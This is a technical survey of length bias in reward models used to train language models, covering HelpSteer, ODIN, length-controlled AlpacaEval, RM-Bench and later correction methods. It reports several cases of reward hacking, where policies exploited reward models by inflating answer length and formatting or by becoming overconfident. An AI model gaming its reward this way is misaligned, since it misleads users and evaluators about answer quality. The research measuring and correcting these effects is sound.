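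*ODIN* tested the method on Open Assistant preferences with a 7-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Both GPT-4 and a panel of eight college students preferred the resulting policies' responses to responses of similar length from standard policies.

The accuracy figures suggest that the separation was less complete than the correlation implies. When people preferred the longer response, the standard reward model matched their choice 86.8% of the time and ODIN matched it 82.4% of the time. When they preferred the shorter one, the standard model matched their choice 39.3% of the time and ODIN 45.4%, both below chance. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that ODIN's quality output still scored the longer response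 higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the standard model. A reward model's scores can therefore have a near-zero correlation with length across all responses even if it usually scores the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher.

ODIN also can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If longer answers are better on average, forcing the correlation between reward and length to zero removes some deserved reward along with the bias. HelpSteer leaves that distinction to annotators, so whether it works better depends on whether they judge length fairly.

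### Training on helpfulness alone

A few months after HelpSteer2, *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested whether the extra attributes were worth having. It trained two regression reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, one on all five attributes and the other on helpfulness alone.

| RewardBench score | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
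| Helpfulness alone | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The simpler model did slightly better overall. It did worse only on Chat-Hard, which tests whether a reward model can tell an excellent answer from a good one. Wang and colleagues had called this category probably the most relevant for improving capable general-purpose models, so the result doesn't clearly count against the attributes. But it doesn't suggest that they make a reward model much more accurate, either. RewardBench accuracy doesn't measure length bias, so the test also doesn't show whether the attributes reduce it.

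This result is consistent with the earlier finding that using helpfulness alone lowered the 340-billion-parameter model's score by 1.0%, because the two models were trained differently. The earlier model had learned all five attributes, and the team ignored four of its outputs. The model here learned only helpfulness, so training could concentrate on that attribute.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* gives two practical reasons to favor the simpler setup. Five objectives may conflict during training, and a model with one output needs no weighted sum. The paper still describes the attributes as useful for explaining a score, for example by showing that a response is high in verbosity but low in complexity. This could help someone reviewing responses.

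It also recommends regression models for filtering training data, because a developer can keep every response that scores above a chosen threshold. A model that predicts only helpfulness on the same scale, instead of all five attributes, has the same advantage. The developer needs the other attributes only to filter by something else, such as excessive wordiness.

The team made its best reward model by training the helpfulness-only model further on people's choices between responses, using a Bradley–Terry loss multiplied by the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3). This raised its RewardBench score to 93.7. A final adjustment that exaggerated the effect of the additional training brought the score to 94.1, the highest on the benchmark in October 2024. The verbosity and complexity ratings were not used directly in this model. Its rewards were also no longer on the fixed scale, and ranged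 from −33.5 to 2.7 for the benchmark's responses.

### The return of named criteria

In 2025, the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset completed the move from ratings to choices between responses. But later that year, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) returned to one of the original objections to preference data, that it doesn't record why people preferred a response. The paper argued that human judgements without explicit criteria leave reward models open to reward hacking, and gave length as an example.

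Reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback brings back named criteria without HelpSteer's five fixed scales. The reward model receives a prompt, a response and a principle, such as "clarity" or "avoidance of repetition", and judges whether the response satisfies the principle. Users can choose the principle when they run the model, whereas HelpSteer's developers had to choose the attributes before collecting ratings.

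The principles came from annotators' written comments on individual responses. A language model extracted each principle, the verdict on it and the words in the comment that supported the verdict. The team discarded verdicts of "partially" and kept a principle only if the other annotators had raised a similar one. About 100,000 of the original 1.2 million extractions remained, covering 1,414 distinct principles. When three volunteers checked a sample, a majority of them agreed with the extracted result in 88.9% of cases.

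Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no verdicts because people use five-point scales differently. For example, they note that it is hard to distinguish a "very concise" response from a "concise" one, and HelpSteer's verbosity scale required that kind of distinction. A binary verdict avoids this problem, but it also makes concision a pass-or-fail criterion. With the original scale, raters could record that an answer was short without implying that it should have been.

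They also removed "helpfulness" from the list of principles because it is an overall judgement, not a specific criterion. It had been the main attribute two years earlier, and in 2024 it was the only one their best regression model needed. Reward models trained on the new data outperformed Bradley–Terry models trained on the same prompts and responses, so specific criteria can improve accuracy when the model receives them as part of the question.

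Length can still affect judgments on a named criterion. If annotators are more likely to call a long answer accurate, a model trained on their comments can learn to do the same. The filter may also have removed disagreements about length, as HelpSteer2's may have, because it would drop a complaint that only one annotator made.

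## Whether the length bias went away

If a reward model favors length, a policy trained against it should start writing longer answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* includes such a test, in which Wang's team trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with three algorithms. DPO learned directly from the annotators' choices, while PPO and REINFORCE maximized the score of the team's best reward model. Their version of REINFORCE samples four responses to each prompt and reinforces those whose reward exceeds the average of the other three.

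| Policy | Mean length on MT Bench, in characters | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,729 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, weighted by strength of preference | 1,515 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 1,843 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 2,200 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on both AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from real users.

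DPO shortened the answers by 12%, but this is weak evidence against a length bias because the policy may have moved toward the length of its training responses, which averaged 1,483 characters. REINFORCE lengthened the answers by 27%. It also raised the reward much further than PPO did, so it had more opportunity to exploit any bias in the reward model. The paper infers from the high length-controlled score that "the extra tokens are meaningful", though it warns that GPT-4 Turbo may be too weak to judge models of this quality.

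Extra words can be useful. When the team asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", the starting model and the DPO and PPO policies each answered two in a single sentence. The REINFORCE policy wrote the word out letter by letter and correctly answered three.

### What length control measures

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, the judge compares the model's response with a baseline response from GPT-4 Turbo and gives the probability that the model's is better. The ordinary score is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the score would be if the two responses were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

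$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δℓ is the difference in length, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference and γ<sub>x</sub> is the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficients φ and ψ measure how strongly the model's results depend on length and difficulty. The tanh function levels off, so extra length has less effect once a response is much longer than the baseline's.

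Dubois and colleagues then set Δℓ to zero and average the predictions. Suppose a model has no general advantage, φ is 0.5 and difficulty has no effect. When its response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the predicted probability is 59%. Setting Δℓ to zero lowers it to 50%.

Length control makes the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its raw score fell from 50.0 to 22.9, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3. With length control, the concise version scored 41.9 and the detailed one 51.6. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models.

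These results make it unlikely that length alone explains REINFORCE's gain of 19.5 points. Among the six models that Dubois and colleagues tested, asking for more detail raised the length-controlled score by at most 5 points. A high score at equal length suggests that the answers improved in some way other than length, but it doesn't show that the extra text was useful. To find out whether the additional 471 characters were useful, someone would have to cut them and see whether the answers got worse.

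Length control can also miss part of the bias. The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing instructions on which the model's response is relatively long with those on which it is relatively short. If the model's responses are longer than the baseline's by a similar amount on every instruction, the regression can hardly distinguish the benefit of length from general quality.

Dubois and colleagues also restrain φ, so that the regression tends to attribute ambiguous cases to quality rather than length. Without the restraint, a developer could truncate a model's weak answers and have the regression attribute their failure to shortness. Answers truncated in this way had a raw score of 3.7, which rose to 25.9 with the unrestrained correction and 12.2 with the restrained one.

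Length control also does not adjust for formatting. Wang and colleagues later used the same reward model to train the newer Llama 3.3, and they report that answers on MT Bench again grew by about a quarter. The number of bold markers per answer rose from 3.2 to 8.3. If the judge favors bold text, the extra bolding can still raise a length-controlled score.

### Short correct answers against long wrong ones

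A more direct approach is to test the reward model on answers whose correctness is known. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

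The benchmark has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the chat category, concise answers average 40 tokens, while detailed plain-text answers average 351 if correct and 406 if incorrect. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

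The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, and the wrong answer has it in the hard ones. In the normal comparisons, the styles match. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on all three, so the gap between easy and hard accuracy measures style bias.

The table combines Liu and colleagues' result for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward with later results from Wang and colleagues. The last two models in the table were trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, a set of more than 40,000 human choices between responses. One was trained on the English portion, which covers general, scientific and coding prompts, and the other on the multilingual portion.

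| Reward model | HelpSteer data used | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | HelpSteer2, all five ratings | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings and then choices | 92.2% | 76.8% | 48.0% | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HelpSteer2, choices only | 91.0% | 82.1% | 64.5% | 26.5 |
| English model | HelpSteer3, English choices | 92.1% | 85.7% | 71.1% | 21.0 |
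| Multilingual model | HelpSteer3, multilingual choices | 86.5% | 85.4% | 80.0% | 6.5 |

All five models favored the more elaborate style to some extent. The second, which supplied the reward in the REINFORCE experiment, did slightly worse than chance on the hard comparisons. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward predicts verbosity separately and has a much smaller gap than the second model, but the two also differ in size, base model and training loss. The third model learned nothing from the verbosity ratings, and its gap is nearly as small, so the comparison gives little reason to credit the smaller gap to rating verbosity separately.

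Liu and colleagues also plotted Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's correctness predictions against its verbosity predictions. Right and wrong answers had clearly different correctness scores only on safety prompts. In math and code the scores overlapped heavily, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the model has trouble separating correctness from other factors. But the scores would overlap in the same way if the model had just failed to detect the errors. Higher correctness scores for detailed answers than for concise ones would be better evidence that the model confuses correctness with length, though even that difference could be legitimate, because HelpSteer counts completeness as part of correctness.

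The two HelpSteer3 models allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base model and a training method. When both answers were concise, the English model ranked the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. When only the wrong answer was detailed, this fell to 59.8%. The multilingual model's rate fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Adding Markdown to the detailed wrong answer lowered the English model's rate by another 4.9 points and the multilingual model's by 1.6.

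Wang and colleagues trace the difference to the data. Preferred responses were on average 3.6% longer than rejected ones in the multilingual portion, 8.7% longer for general prompts, 10.6% longer for science and 19.4% longer for code, where the guidelines had asked annotators to check for sufficient comments.

### A small preference and a threefold increase

Wang and colleagues then used three of these reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with the same leave-one-out version of REINFORCE.

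| Reward model used in training | Arena Hard score | Mean length on Arena Hard, in characters | Headings per answer | Bold markers per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.4 | 3,020 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Multilingual model | 69.8 | 2,946 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 80.7 | 3,558 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| English model | 87.0 | 10,203 | 9.0 | 20.1 |

The English model's policy wrote answers more than three times as long as the starting model's, and the increase was similar on the other two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned the annotators' mild preference for longer responses and that reinforcement learning let the policy exploit it by writing answers much longer than those in the training data. Researchers had described the same process in 2023. The answers grew longer even though the annotation guidelines said verbosity should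 usually not affect the choice.

Wang and colleagues partly defend the result. One prompt asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The starting model wrote a tune and briefly explained it. The English model's policy added an introduction to the notation, a list of software and tips on composing. Wang and colleagues argue that skipping unwanted sections is easier for a user than asking a follow-up question, and that beginners would benefit most. But the additions aren't all correct. The policy set the basic note length to an eighth note and then called a note of four eighths a whole note, when it is a half note.

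The English model's policy also had the highest scores on MT Bench and on WildBench, a set of 1,024 varied user prompts. It isn't clear how much of this advantage is real, because language models judged all three benchmarks and such judges tend to favor long answers. The paper has no length-controlled score for this policy because the team had replaced length-controlled AlpacaEval, whose prompts had become too simple, with WildBench.

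The two training runs differed in more than the reward model. Each used prompts from its own reward model's data, and the selected checkpoint came after 430 steps with the English reward model but after 90 with the multilingual one. The English reward model was also more accurate on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify correct answers (73.7% against 69.4%). Some of the advantage of the policy trained with it could therefore come from better judgement or longer training.

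The third policy's results suggest that most of the gain didn't require such long answers. It was trained with the older HelpSteer2 reward model, and its answers were only 18% longer than the starting model's, yet it achieved about three-quarters of the English policy's improvement on Arena Hard.

### Whether length should count

ODIN and length-controlled AlpacaEval are both designed to remove the effect of length. Bu and colleagues (2025) objected that the right length depends on the query, so a uniform correction can make a reward model less accurate. More recent experiments support part of this objection.

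*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B produced a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose correct answer, after correction |
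|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an older Open Assistant model | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model is biased toward longer answers. It can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when they are of similar length, but it usually picks the correct answer when that is the longer one. The four newer models are biased against longer answers. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for long answers. A reward model might reasonably give a lower score to a 477-word solution to a simple problem, but not so low that a wrong answer scores higher. Some of the drop may also come from mistakes or confusing passages that the small language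 model added when it expanded the solutions.

Even these models don't penalize length everywhere. On the more varied responses in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.37 for the AllenAI model and 0.27 for the Skywork Llama model. A reward model can apparently undervalue long answers to arithmetic problems and still give longer answers higher rewards overall, so the effect of length is hard to describe as a single bias with a single correction.

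Fein and colleagues' own correction changes the reward model's internal representation *h*. They average the representations of the verbose answers, subtract the average for the concise ones and scale the difference to a unit vector *p*. They then remove the part of *h* that lies in this direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The correction narrowed the difference between concise and verbose answers in all five models. It hardly changed accuracy on the concise answers, except in DeBERTa. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 responses to AlpacaEval prompts, the length-controlled score improved for four of the five.

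But removing length from the reward can create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 against the Skywork Llama reward model with a penalty on every token. With the strongest penalty, mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change, but accuracy on the open-ended questions of TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. The trained model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their starting levels.

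Lamparth and colleagues think one bias replaced another. In their view, a policy pushed to be brief drops its hedges because hedging takes up words and reward models tend to favor confident answers. The loss of accuracy is clear, but the rise in confidence is small, and confidence alone doesn't make an answer wrong. The policy may also have lost accuracy because it had fewer words in which to work out its answers.

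They also tested a published method that corrects rewards for length across a whole set of prompts. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models now favored shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. HelpSteer2's correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is also pooled across prompts, so a similar bias could remain among responses to the same prompt.

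Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score based only on a fixed set of responses, such as RM-Bench's, can distinguish a successful correction from one that goes too far or shifts the bias elsewhere. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response, because the outcome also depends on which responses the policy tends to write. They recommend training policies on the corrected reward and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

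Neither study tested any of NVIDIA's HelpSteer reward models. An earlier Skywork dataset included HelpSteer2, so HelpSteer2's annotations may have influenced the Skywork V2 models, but the results can't show how well HelpSteer's ratings work.

### Length relative to what?

Part of the problem with a penalty on every token is that a policy can gain from brevity even when its answer is worthless. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty:

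$$\hat{R} = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here *R* is the original reward, ℓ is the response's length, ℓ̄ is the average length of the policy's responses to the same prompt, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. If α is 1, a response of average length keeps half its reward, and a response half as long keeps two-thirds.

Suppose a worthless response of half the average length has a reward of 0, and a poor response of average length has a reward of 0.1. If the length factor were added to the reward, the worthless response would score higher, 0.67 to 0.60. Multiplying the reward by the length factor instead gives the worthless response 0 and the poor one 0.05.

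Li and colleagues tried this in RLHF with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The reward rose as much as in standard training, but the responses were much shorter. Their length increased moderately early in training and then declined. The method also worked on math, where a program can check the answers. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it scored 44.0 with an average of 8,760 tokens, while standard training scored 41.0 with 12,885.

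The adjustment depends on the prompt only through what the policy currently writes. If two responses earn the same original reward, the shorter one always gets the higher adjusted reward, even if both are too short. Length-controlled AlpacaEval instead uses the length of the baseline's response as its reference point, which may also be wrong for the prompt.

HelpSteer rates verbosity relative to the prompt, which is closer to Bu and colleagues' view. Accurate verbosity predictions could therefore help a developer penalize padding without penalizing every long answer.

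Wang and colleagues did not test this idea when they trained the HelpSteer3 policies. They had annotators rate verbosity for that dataset too, but they trained the reward models in these experiments only on the choices between responses. A direct test would train two policies from the same starting model on the same prompts, use the verbosity ratings in only one of the rewards, and compare the policies' factual accuracy as well as their length.
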